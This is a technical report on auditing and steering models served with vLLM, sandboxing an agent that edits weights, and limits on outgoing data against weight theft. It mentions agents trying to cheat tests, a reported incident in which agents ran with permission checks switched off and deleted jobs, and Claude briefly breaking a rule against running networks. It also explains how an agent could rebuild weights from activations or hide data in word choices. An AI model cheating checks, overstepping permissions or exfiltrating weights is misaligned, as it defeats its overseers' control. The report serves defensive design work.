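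A hook that receives this table must identify which rows belong to the request it should steer, and those rows change at every pass. vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies them using information that vLLM already keeps. According to its documentation, Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the user sends a steering vector with an ordinary request and specifies the layers, strength and token positions. At each pass, the plugin looks up where each request's rows begin and end, and adds the vector only to the rows of the request it came with. One batch can therefore contain a steered request, a request whose activations the plugin records, and an ordinary chat.

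The developers of vLLM-Lens tested its speed by using Meta's OPT-30B on one GPU to generate 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, while recording every token's activations at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, another interpretability library. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without any recording. The developers measured recording, not steering, and used the cluster they had optimised the plugin for. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four.

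vLLM-Lens takes steering settings in the same request as the prompt. The plugin registers itself with vLLM on installation, and its documentation describes no separate permission for steering, so anyone who can send prompts to the server may also be able to steer its answers. An operator can put the server behind a gateway that removes the steering fields from unauthorised requests. The same gateway could check an auditing agent's vector, layer and strength against the agent's permission record.

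### Configuring vLLM Hook

IBM's vLLM Hook keeps its settings in a JSON file (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). The file specifies the model and contains instructions for a worker, the component that records or changes activations inside vLLM. For the steering worker, the instructions are the steering method, a strength coefficient, the layers, and the path to the vector file. The project's README, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, shows a folder of these files, arranged by use and model.

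Steering in vLLM adds little delay. In a demonstration on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reported about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, compared with 25 seconds for steering in Hugging Face's library.

A request can override the steering settings in the file. This suggests that the file's settings apply to any request without its own, so a customer's request might be steered by default. An operator should check how the server handles requests without their own settings before loading a steering configuration.

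### Two requests in one batch

Suppose a batch contains an auditor's three-token prompt followed by a customer's two-token prompt. Each token's activation is a row with two entries, and the auditor wants to add αv = (2, 0) to the rows for their own prompt. A correct tool adds αv to the first three rows and leaves the last two unchanged.

| Row | Request | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
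| 0 | Auditor | (3, 4) | (5, 4) |
| 1 | Auditor | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | Auditor | (0, 5) | (2, 5) |
| 3 | Customer | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 4 | Customer | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

At the next pass, each request contributes one new token, so the auditor has only row 0 and the customer has row 1. A tool that still steers rows 0 to 2 will also steer the customer's activation, changing it from (4, 2) to (6, 2), for example. If the customer's request instead moves to row 0 and the tool steers only that row, the auditor gets an unsteered answer and may conclude that the vector has no effect.

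A hook that nobody removes can do more damage. Hooks written in private notebooks commonly add the vector to every row, since all the rows belong to the same person. On a shared server, such a hook would steer every customer's requests until someone removed it or restarted the server. The server would report no error, and the answers might still be fluent.

vLLM-Lens avoids this by leaving its hooks in place and having them act only on requests that ask for an intervention. The tool then has to discard each request's settings when the request ends. Its documentation does not explain when it does so.

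### Cached state from a steered request

Even if the hook changes only the correct rows, steering can reach another user through the server's cache. To process a new token, a model uses vectors called keys and values that it computed for the earlier tokens. vLLM stores these in blocks and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as a company's standard instructions.

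Steering at one layer changes the keys and values at every later layer. Suppose the next layer stores each activation unchanged as its value. A token with the activation (3, 4) then has the value (3, 4) normally and (5, 4) under steering. Suppose a customer's new token has the value (1, 0) and attends equally to that token and itself. The result should be (3, 4)/2 + (1, 0)/2 = (2, 2). If the customer's request reuses the steered value, the result is (3, 2), even though no hook modified the customer's rows.

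According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine identifies a block by its tokens, the blocks before it, and extra information such as image fingerprints and adapter IDs. It includes adapter IDs because two adapters can produce different keys and values for the same text. Steering can also change the keys and values, but the documentation does not list it among the extras. A full block becomes available immediately to other requests in the same batch, so the customer's request can be affected even if it runs in the same batch as the steered one.

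Cache reuse can also spoil an audit. In the Seer example, the server returned an unsteered answer, a steered answer and one produced with a random vector, all to the same message. On vLLM, the three runs could share cached blocks. If the steered run came first, the supposedly unsteered run might start from steered keys and values. If the unsteered run came first, the steered run might reuse its unsteered blocks, and steering would affect only the tokens after them.

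Steered state can also persist within one conversation. *Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for a paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, calls this "KV-cache contamination" and reports that it makes answers progressively less coherent over several turns. An auditor who switches steering off partway through a conversation should therefore recompute the earlier turns before treating the next answer as a baseline.

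vLLM already has a feature that would separate the caches. A request can include a value called a cache salt, and only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks. vLLM introduced salts to stop attackers from guessing other users' prompts by timing the server's responses. A gateway could derive the salt from the vector, layer, strength and token positions, so that requests share blocks only if they have the same intervention. The agent should not choose its own salt, because it could pick one that customers use. A simpler option is to switch prefix caching off. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching* confirms that the engine then reuses nothing across requests, at the cost of computing every prompt in full.

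### What the tools guard against

Blum and colleagues built their own system for running interpretability tools inside vLLM, which makes a useful comparison with the other two.

| Fault | vLLM-Lens | vLLM Hook | OrigaMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added to the wrong rows | Looks up each request's rows at every pass | Selects requests individually when recording; the paper does not show the equivalent steering code | Updates a list of which tools apply to which requests at every pass |
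| Steering left on | Acts only on requests that include steering settings | Keeps default settings in a file, which requests can override | Operator switches tools on and off; a request can exclude an active tool |
| Steered cache reused | Not covered in the documentation | Not covered in the paper or README | Does not support different tools for requests that share a cached prefix |

None of the three projects reports steering reaching another user's request, so the cache fault is a risk inferred from how vLLM works. The code of vLLM-Lens or vLLM Hook may prevent it in a way the documents don't describe. Only OrigaMI's developers state the limitation. They also warn that their system lacks the strict memory separation between simultaneously running tools that production use would require.

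OrigaMI's rule for choosing requests suits a provider's own monitoring better than an audit, because a safety monitor should cover every request unless someone excludes it. An audit's experimental steering vectors should affect only requests where someone has asked for them, as in vLLM-Lens.

An operator can test for leaks by sending a fixed set of customer prompts to the server three times: alone, alongside unsteered requests, and alongside requests with a very strong steering vector. Some of the prompts should begin with the same text as the requests sent with them, so that the test covers the cache. The second run is needed because changing the batch can cause small rounding differences, which occasionally change a word. If the answers change much more in the third run than in the second, steering is probably leaking. In a related check, Blum and colleagues found that OrigaMI gave exactly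 the same output as ordinary vLLM when no steering tool was running.

### When the change is meant to last

In some proposals, an agent's intervention is meant to affect later users. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026), a research agenda published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a doctor who questions a medical model's answer. An agent investigates the model's internal activity, explains the answer in medical terms and, if the doctor asks for a correction, changes the model, either by editing its weights or by steering SAE features for similar questions in future. Barez wants corrections to be permanent so that each one benefits later patients.

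One of his examples shows how this could go wrong. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system finds that the model gave too little weight to the flight and jet lag. The system then steers the model's answers to similar questions at the doctor's request. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which needs urgent treatment. If the correction makes the model quicker to suggest jet lag, the next patient could be worse off.

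The agenda includes safeguards. The agent tests several interventions on held-out questions, predicts their side effects, and asks the user to approve one. After applying it, the system checks whether the fault is gone, whether other abilities have suffered, and whether the fault has returned in another form. Barez also proposes continuous monitoring and acknowledges that corrections may interact badly as they accumulate.

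However, the person who requests the change also approves it, and the full set of checks comes after the model has changed. If a check fails, the agenda recommends further investigation or a broader intervention, but it doesn't describe how to restore the earlier version. It calls for access controls only in general terms. These gaps are understandable in a research agenda, but an operator would have to fill them before letting an agent's corrections reach patients.

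Ko and colleagues present vLLM Hook as a way to patch a deployed model without taking it offline. An agent that can edit the server's configuration file, or replace the vector it points to, could change the service for every user without changing the weights. Because this change persists, permission to make it should be as tightly restricted as permission to save new weights.

### From the audit to the live service

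The agent should therefore develop a correction on a separate copy of the model and have no permission to write to the live server. For the patient with the cough, it would submit a proposed configuration, the vector file, and the evidence that led to them.

The proposal also has to define "similar questions". OrigaMI can run a method that reads the activations at layer 12, measures their similarity to a condition vector, and steers layers 15 to 23 only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the condition vector is (1, 0), the threshold is 0.8, and the original patient's question produces the activation (4, 2). The cosine similarity is 4/√(4² + 2²), or about 0.89, so the server steers the answer. A question about a patient who also has a swollen leg, another possible sign of a clot, might produce (4, 2.5). Its similarity is about 0.85, so the server steers that answer too, even though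 guessing jet lag would be dangerous for this patient.

Regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before, need to include such near misses. They should also cover general medical questions and the model's safety behaviour, which steering can weaken. Barez's checks would be a good basis for these tests if they ran before release. The agent should not be able to edit the tests or see all of them in advance, because Anthropic caught similar agents trying to cheat.

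The test version should include every correction already in force. Suppose the model recommends urgent care when an internal score is above 6, and a patient scores 7. Two corrections each lower the score by 0.6. Either one alone leaves it at 6.4, so both would pass separate tests, but together they lower it to 5.8 and the model no longer recommends urgent care.

Someone other than the requesting doctor and the agent should then approve the release. A second doctor can judge the medical content, and whoever runs the service can judge the technical risk. They should read some of the changed answers, since an average score can hide a very bad answer. Their approval should apply only to specific files, identified by hash, so that the agent cannot replace the vector afterwards.

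A version record should list those hashes, the model, layers, strength, condition, test results and approvers. The server should store the version number with every answer. If the correction turns out to be harmful, the operator can find the patients whose doctors received affected answers.

To undo the correction, the operator restores the previous configuration and clears the cache, because steered blocks could otherwise remain in use. According to an answer in another vLLM forum thread, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, cached blocks have no expiry time and stay until the server needs the memory or the operator resets the cache. Conversations that already contain steered answers are harder to repair, because the model will read those answers again at the next turn. The operator may have to end those conversations or mark the affected answers.

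### A dedicated copy or a shared one

An audit can run on its own copy of the model or on the copy that serves customers. A dedicated copy keeps most of the faults described here from reaching customers, but it needs its own GPUs. In a vLLM-Lens test with Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, running three lie-detection probes on 371 examples took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs, or about 1.2 GPU-hours. The same test with Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two GPUs.

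An agent's audit can take many more GPU-hours, because the GPUs sit idle while the agent reads and plans. An agent that kept the same 16 GPUs for two hours would use 32 GPU-hours. Several agents could reduce this waste by sharing the audit copy, and tools such as vLLM-Lens suit that arrangement well. A bookkeeping error would then spoil another audit instead of a customer's answer. The operator would still need cache salts, because auditors may ask the same questions under different interventions.

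A shared copy of the model avoids the cost of extra hardware but may slow the service for everyone. When Blum and colleagues ran nine interpretability tools one at a time, throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. Running six at once reduced it by 9.7%, and sparse autoencoders on five layers reduced it by up to 29.9%. Less specialised software can be far slower; in their tests, steering one layer with NNsight increased the average time between tokens by 154%.

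The best argument for auditing a shared copy is that customers use that same copy. A separate copy might have compressed weights, a different system prompt or no output filter, so an auditor could miss a fault or find one that customers never encounter. An operator can avoid most of these differences by building the audit copy from the same weights, software version and settings, then comparing its unsteered answers with the live service's. Switching off prefix caching on the audit copy should not matter, since according to vLLM, caching "won't change model outputs" in ordinary use.

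A dedicated copy doesn't receive real customers' requests, so it may miss faults that appear only with unusual inputs or under heavy load. The operator can generate artificial load, or replay recorded requests if privacy rules allow. If a fault appears only in the live service, the operator can record the relevant activity there and steer only the dedicated copy.

The live service can keep some hooks even when audits run elsewhere. Blum and colleagues mention that Google has deployed probes that detect misuse in its Gemini service, and such monitors need to read activations during real conversations. The live server can run these monitors with fixed settings while its gateway rejects every steering request from an auditing agent.

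## Weight-space programming with Claude: a sandbox for an agent that works on weights

An agent that develops a correction on a separate copy of a model needs a workspace where it can read and change the weights. Researchers seldom describe such a workspace in detail, but Kundu (2026) published the sandbox rules, the code and every transcript for *Same Fix, Different Weights*.

The study repeats experiments that MIT researchers presented on 2 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*. The MIT team gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of neural networks as plain numbers and asked it to work out what the networks did, repair them, or write new ones without training. The team called this weight-space programming. Kundu gave similar tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

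### What Claude did with the weights

The networks ranged from game-playing policies with about 1,500 weights to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3.5-0.8B. The Qwen model, the larger of the two, has 752 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the Llama model in AuditBench.

In some experiments, Claude read the weights in its prompt and replied with a list of edits. A parser applied the edits and ignored the rest of the reply. One network had to drive a car out of a valley by swinging back and forth, and it never succeeded before the edits. All five of Claude's edits raised its success rate to at least 99.9%. Claude ran no code, so these experiments needed no sandbox. But the method suits only tiny networks, since an Atari policy with 13,586 weights took up about 36,000 tokens.

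Claude was better at reading a network's structure than at guessing its training data. It recognised all ten untrained networks. When asked which language three text models had learned from, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, though one model had learned from Python code and another from romanised Japanese.

Experiment 7 was the closest to an audit. Kundu trained three pairs of Gemma models, each with one honest and one sycophantic member, and Claude had to pick the sycophant. It was right in all six runs using the weights alone. But three pairs is a small sample, and the sycophants had learned to copy answer labels, which left an unusually visible trace. In six more runs, Claude could also call a function that returned only attention patterns, which show the parts of the text each attention head reads from. It was right again, and every head it named attended more to the user's suggestion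 in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. None of the heads it had named from the weights alone did, but its claims about those heads concerned what they write, which attention patterns do not show.

### A small edit to a language model

In the last experiment, Claude had to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without training it. The original model scored 6.7% on the MATH-500 benchmark because 93.3% of its answers hit the length limit, most of them stuck in a loop. With a budget of 50 batches of practice problems, Claude raised the score to 58.1%. It made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely, and it scaled down the last normalisation layer, which shrinks the scores of all tokens.

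Shrinking the scores has the same effect as changing a sampling setting. A model picks a token with score z with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If an edit multiplies every score by s, then

exp(sz/T) = exp(z/(T/s))

Two of the runs used T = 0.6 and s = 0.6. With these values, the edited model samples as the original would at temperature 1. Suppose one token's score is 3 higher than another's. At T = 0.6, the original model is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to sample the higher-scoring token, and the edited model is e³, or about 20, times as likely. By itself, this change raised the MATH-500 score to 22.1%.

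It also strengthened the presence penalty, which discourages tokens that the answer already contains, from 1.5 to an effective 2.5, although vLLM rejects any value above 2. Claude was not trying to evade that limit, but an operator who caps sampling settings can't rely on the cap if the agent is allowed to write weights.

A cap on the number of changed weights would be a poor substitute. The 58.1% edit changed 6,144 weights. The run with only ten practice batches changed 18.5 million, about 3,000 times as many, and scored 51.4%. In that run, a fault in Kundu's software stopped Claude from saving the large table that holds the scores for words like "Wait". This blocked the small edit, so Claude got a similar effect by editing eight matrices in the last four layers.

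Kundu tested the edited models on mathematics and instruction following but not on refusals, so the study does not show whether the edits made the models less safe.

### The sandbox rules

Claude's Python session ran in a child process on a Mac, with copies of the weights. A parent process outside the sandbox handled everything that required running a network. For example, Claude's code could request a batch of Go games, and the parent would check the remaining budget, arrange the games and return a summary. The parent kept the budget count where Claude's code could not change it.

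A sandbox profile and an import hook restricted the child process. The profile is a list of rules that macOS enforces, and the hook is Python code that prevents certain packages from loading. Kundu explains the reasons for only some of the rules, so several of the threats in this table are inferred from what the rule blocks.

| Rule | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
| Start in a fresh working directory | Finding files from earlier runs, or overwriting the project's own |
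| Deny all network access | Downloading a published solution or another model; sending data out |
| Deny the home and temporary directories | Reading the answer key, the project's code, stored models or personal files |
| Block the game packages and the project's code | Playing extra games outside the budget |
| Block the creation and killing of processes | Starting a program without the import hook; stopping the parent |
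| Remove variables whose names start with ANTHROPIC_ | Using the researcher's API key |

The rule on directories mattered most for the validity of the results. In Experiment 7, the answer key recorded which model in each pair was sycophantic. An agent that found this file could have scored 100% without examining the weights, and its score would have looked like a real finding.

The first version of the profile denied access only to the project's folder. While preparing Experiment 7, Kundu noticed that this left the downloaded models readable, including the original Gemma. Claude could have subtracted the original from each trained copy to see exactly what training had changed. Kundu extended the rule to the whole home directory, then checked the earlier transcripts and found no attempt by Claude's code to open files.

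For Experiment 7, the software also created a separate directory of weights for each run, made it read-only, and deleted it afterwards. Simultaneous runs could list each other's directories but not usefully read them.

### What the self-test established

Before the first run of Experiment 7, a self-test tried to open the answer key, the project folder, the store of downloaded models, and the home and temporary directories. Each attempt had to fail with a PermissionError, the error Python raises when the system refuses access. Requiring this particular error is good practice. A mistyped path would also make an attempt fail, normally with a different error, and if any error counted, that failure could be mistaken for a working restriction.

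The network test was weaker. It confirmed that Python refused to load `socket`, the standard module for network connections. The import hook causes that refusal, so the test never reached the rule in the macOS profile. That rule may well work, but the test would have passed without it. A better test would attempt a connection from a program running under the same profile without the hook.

An operator should run the self-test before every audit, since a software update or a moved folder can break a rule, and should cancel the audit if any check fails. The test should also try to overwrite the original weights. It should confirm that permitted operations still work, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass a test that only tries forbidden ones.

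Even a complete self-test covers only the attempts somebody thought to include. Kundu did not have anyone attack the sandbox, and Claude's clean transcripts show how Claude behaved, not that the sandbox would have stopped a determined agent.

### Weak points in the design

The profile allows everything by default and then lists exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this approach, and the readable model store was the kind of mistake they predicted. The final version still allows access to any location outside the listed directories, such as an external drive, if the user's ordinary file permissions allow it. A profile that denied everything by default would be safer but would take longer to write, because Python depends on many system files.

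The rule on credentials has the same weakness. It removes only variables with one prefix, so a token for another service would stay in the environment. The parent could instead start the child with an empty environment and add only the variables the child needs.

The import hook runs in the same process as the Claude code it restricts. The macOS profile provides a second barrier for files and the network, but the hook may be the only barrier for the game packages, since the profile lets the child read the Python environment. The hook is adequate against an agent that forgets a rule, but the operator should leave the packages out of the child's environment to guard against an agent that wants to break the rule.

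Kundu acknowledges that this sandbox is not a container, and a hostile agent would require stronger isolation. The design is reasonable for a cooperative agent working on public weights. It would also not fully protect secret weights, because the network rule applies only to Claude's code, and Anthropic still receives whatever that code prints.

### Rules that the sandbox could not enforce

Claude's instructions forbade it to run the networks itself, even on invented inputs. No sandbox rule could enforce this, because Claude had the weights and was allowed to multiply matrices, which is most of what running a network involves. Kundu therefore searched the transcripts for suspicious code and read the passages the search flagged.

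In Experiment 5b, where Claude wrote game-playing networks with a limited number of test games, the search flagged nothing. Reading the transcripts revealed a minor breach in which Claude had computed the first layer's response to two made-up inputs. Claude pointed this out itself one turn later. If a ban on running the model matters, the operator should keep the weights outside the agent's process and offer approved calculations as functions, as Seer's fixed list does.

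### How to store a weight edit

In the language-model experiment, Claude's session held the weights as read-only arrays. This mainly prevents accidents, because the agent's code shares a process with the arrays. A second copy of the original weights on the GPU server gave better protection, because Claude could reach it only through the practice function. Every run began from the original weights.

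To save an edit, Claude submitted replacements for the tensors (arrays of weights) it was changing. The server applied them, confirmed that every other tensor was bit-for-bit identical to the original, and reported how many weights had changed. Kundu stored the finished edits as differences from the original model. A list of 6,144 positions and their new values takes up about 37 kilobytes, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. To undo an edit, the operator loads the original without the difference file.

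The check has to come after the server converts the numbers to the format the model runs in. Claude worked with 32-bit numbers, but the model uses a 16-bit format in which the next value above 1 is about 1.008. If an agent changes a weight from 1 to 1.001, the server rounds it back to 1 and the edit is lost. Kundu's server counted these lost edits. The operator should compute the edit's checksum, or hash, on the converted version.

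Some large edits fit into an adapter. In the ten-batch run, Claude removed 35% of a two-dimensional subspace from several matrices, a partial form of the ablation edit described earlier. Qwen's MLP output matrices each have 1,024 × 3,584 entries, or about 3.7 million. Since the edit changes each matrix along only two directions, a pair of thin matrices with a total of 2 × (1,024 + 3,584) = 9,216 numbers can represent that change exactly, before rounding.

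An adapter is useless or harmful on the wrong model, so its file should identify the model it was made for. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) proposes compiling plain-language task descriptions into small neural programs. The accompanying package's file format, described on PyPI, can store an adapter and requires the name of the model that runs it. For an audit, the file should also contain that model's checksum, because a model can change while its name stays the same.

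The operator should also keep the instructions that produced the edit. In *BrainSurgery*, Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues observe that researchers often change weights with "fragile ad-hoc Python scripts", and they offer a tool that instead works from a declared list of operations. Claude's 58.1% edit would need only a few lines: multiply the last normalisation layer by 0.68, four "Wait" rows by 0.7, and one other row by 1.25. A reviewer can understand those lines much more easily than 6,144 numbers.

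Checksums before and after the audit show whether the original has changed, and a checksum of the edit ties it to its test results. In Experiment 5b, Claude used its last permitted test of a network for the Atari game Breakout, found a sign error, and saved a correction it could no longer test. The corrected network never served the ball and scored 0 in all 100 games, while the best version Claude had tested would have averaged 31.7. Releasing an edit only if its checksum matches a tested version, as with the steering corrections, would block untested changes.

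When the permission expires, the system should delete the agent's working copies, as Kundu's software did in Experiment 7. Both research teams published their edited networks, which is sensible for small public models with no dangerous abilities. An edit that weakens a model's refusals should instead go into restricted storage with a deletion date. So should any edit to a secret model, because the difference file can reveal the original. If a file contains weights that the agent multiplied by 0.6, anyone who knows this can divide by 0.6 to recover the originals. The deletion date also has to apply to the instructions and transcripts, since someone with the original model can rebuild the edit from a few lines.

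## Anthropic's limits on outgoing data: weight theft by an agent that can read activations

Kundu's edits to a small model fit into a 37-kilobyte file, but a full copy of one of Anthropic's largest models takes up several terabytes. Anthropic uses this size as a defence. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include more than 100 security controls. Many follow common practice, but one, egress bandwidth control, restricts how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this control as more unusual and experimental.

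### How the limit works

Model weights are so large that copying them should produce unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block. In its announcement, Anthropic called its controls preliminary but expected to reach limits on outgoing data so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty copying the weights before someone noticed. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

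A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Copying it takes 140 seconds over a connection of 1 GB per second, but two weeks under a cap of 10 GB a day. A 2-terabyte model takes 200 days under the same cap. The 10 GB cap is only an example, because Anthropic's descriptions of the control give no figure. An operator should base the calculation on the smallest copy worth stealing. At four bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model is only 35 GB, and a thief could copy it in three and a half days.

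Anthropic still used the control in 2026. Its February 2026 risk report lists it first among ten notable security controls, and the April report on Claude Mythos Preview repeats the list. There, Anthropic adds that the model occasionally receives relatively sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing data. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the August report lists the same ten controls but redacts caveats on six without identifying which. Outsiders therefore know that the limit exists, but not how strict it is or what exceptions it has.

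### When an audit looks like theft

Suppose an auditing agent exports the activations from one layer of a model that is 10,000 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, each token produces 20 kilobytes and a million tokens produce 20 GB. After 7 million tokens, the agent has exported 140 GB, as much as the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model. If activations and weights use the same number of bytes, the two volumes are equal after

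tokens = number of parameters / activations exported per token

Exporting every layer's activations takes far fewer tokens to match the number of weights in the model. Llama 3.3 70B has about 655,000 residual-stream activations per token, so it takes about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

A strict volume limit would stop this audit, but if the operator raises the limit for the audit, a thief can use the same allowance. Inspecting the files may not help much to distinguish theft from the audit, because weights and activations are both long lists of numbers in the same format.

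The operator can avoid the conflict by analysing the activations next to the model and exporting only the results. To find a direction for flattery, for example, the agent might compare average activations over a million tokens. The raw data would be 20 GB, but the resulting vector is 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes. At 1,000 vectors a day, the agent would export 20 MB daily and take about 19 years to export 140 GB. It would take just as long if the agent filled its "vectors" with pieces of the weights, because the limit is on the number of bytes and doesn't depend on anyone recognising what they contain.

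The limit has to count everything that leaves, including printed output and error messages, across all the agents combined. If 100 agents audit a model in parallel and each may export 1 GB a day, they can remove 140 GB in less than a day and a half. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an extreme version in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene. The paper also points out that a leak lasting months or years may be harmless, because the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. An operator could therefore set the limit so that copying the weights takes longer than they will stay valuable.

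Some audits will still need raw data, and agents could request it through the procedure Anthropic uses for employees who need access to weights. The employee authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the permission expires automatically. If an agent needed to export 20 GB of activations, people would supply both the key and the approval.

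### How reading becomes copying

An operator might assume that an agent can't learn the weights if it may read activations but not parameters. For a linear layer, this is wrong. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, so if the columns of X are inputs and the columns of Y are the corresponding outputs,

Y = WX

Suppose the agent records two tokens. The input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 4), and the input (2, 1) gives (4, 7). Subtracting the first pair from the second shows that the input (1, 0) would give (1, 3), which is the first column of W. Subtracting this new pair from the first shows that (0, 1) would give (2, 1), which is the second column. W therefore has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the agent has copied it without opening the file that contains the matrix.

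The inputs have to be independent. If the second input had been (2, 2), its output would have been (6, 8), which is just twice the first pair and adds no information. A matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) would fit both observations equally well. In general, a layer that takes n numbers as input requires n independent inputs, and then

W = YX⁻¹

Real activations contain rounding errors, so an agent would need more than n tokens and would recover only a close approximation of the weights. For a layer 10,000 wide, it would need somewhat more than 10,000 tokens, which a busy agent could process in an afternoon.

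Calculating a layer's weights from its inputs and outputs defeats a permission scope that forbids reading parameters but allows unlimited reading of those activations. It doesn't defeat the volume limit, because exporting the activations is slower than exporting the matrix. A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights takes up 200 MB, while the inputs and outputs for 10,000 tokens take up 400 MB. But if the agent can do the calculation next to the model, it also ends up with a copy of the matrix there, which it can compress and send out.

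Averaging the activations first does not prevent this. The average of the two inputs above is (1.5, 1) and the average of the outputs is (3.5, 5.5), and W maps the first average to the second just as it maps a single token's input to its output. Averages over enough different groups of tokens therefore reveal the matrix too. A safer summary reports the result of a test, such as how strongly a direction predicts flattery, without including matching inputs and outputs.

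Restricting where the agent reads is more effective. The model applies nonlinear operations between one layer's residual stream and the next, so the simple calculation does not work across them. An agent that can read only one point in the middle of the network never sees both the input and the output of a linear layer. But an agent that can read the last activations does see both for the matrix that converts them into a score for every possible next token, because those scores are part of the model's ordinary output.

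In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this last matrix without access to any activations. They extracted it from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary API for less than $20. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

The scores reveal the width because a model has far more possible tokens than activations. Ada has a width of 1,024, so however many sets of scores someone collects, they vary in only 1,024 independent directions. But the scores alone cannot determine the matrix completely. For any invertible matrix A,

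Y = WX = (WA)(A⁻¹X)

so WA would produce the same scores from different activations. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered the matrix only "up to symmetries". An auditing agent that can read the last activations knows X as well as Y, and this ambiguity disappears.

The attack extracted one layer of each model, a small part of the whole. But it gives an operator whose weights are secret another reason to return only the chosen token instead of the full scores.

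### Which thieves the limits are meant to stop

How strict these measures should be depends on who might want the weights. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise as follows.

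| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (a plausible claim, not a likely one) |

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are closest to SL3. They are meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. They are also not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

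An auditing agent that attaches hooks to a model has this kind of access. Anthropic wrote the definition with people in mind, and its risk reports consider theft by a model separately, as self-exfiltration. Still, an operator who relies on such protections should not assume that they were designed for an agent that already has this access.

An incident in the August report, as ai.rud.is describes it, shows why the network should enforce the limit. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of the agents deleted many jobs. Nothing suggests that these agents tried to take weights, but a cap on the cluster's outgoing traffic would have applied to them even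 if no one was reading their transcripts.

The security of weights on rented hardware also depends on the company that owns the hardware. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post, argues that a developer's weight security can be no better than its compute provider's, and concludes that Anthropic is probably not protected against corporate spies at the companies that host its models. That conclusion is an outsider's inference, and Anthropic says it requires equivalent controls from its partners. The argument about compute providers is sound, though, and applies equally to an auditor who rents a GPU for a secret model.

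*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out what the top level would require, starting with measures that a developer must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the original framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways to attack and defines five new levels for this knowledge.

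The second report is relevant to audits because limiting the volume of outgoing data does little to protect know-how. RAND observes that some insights fit into a brief conversation. An auditing agent's summary might explain in two paragraphs how a developer trained its model to avoid some fault, which could be worth more to a competitor than a gigabyte of activations. To prevent such a leak, someone has to read the summary before it goes out.

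### Checking the text that leaves

A model that serves customers has to send out text, and a large service sends out hundreds of gigabytes a day. A limit on outgoing data low enough to stop theft might therefore stop the service. Someone who controls the server can hide data in this text by choosing between words that both sound natural. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, each choice between them carries one bit. An auditing agent that can attach arbitrary code to the model could do the same.

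Rinberg and colleagues detect weights hidden in a model's answers by repeating the computation on a trusted server. A language model generates tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same tokens. The service logs the seed with every answer. The trusted server reruns a secret random sample of the answers and looks for tokens that differ.

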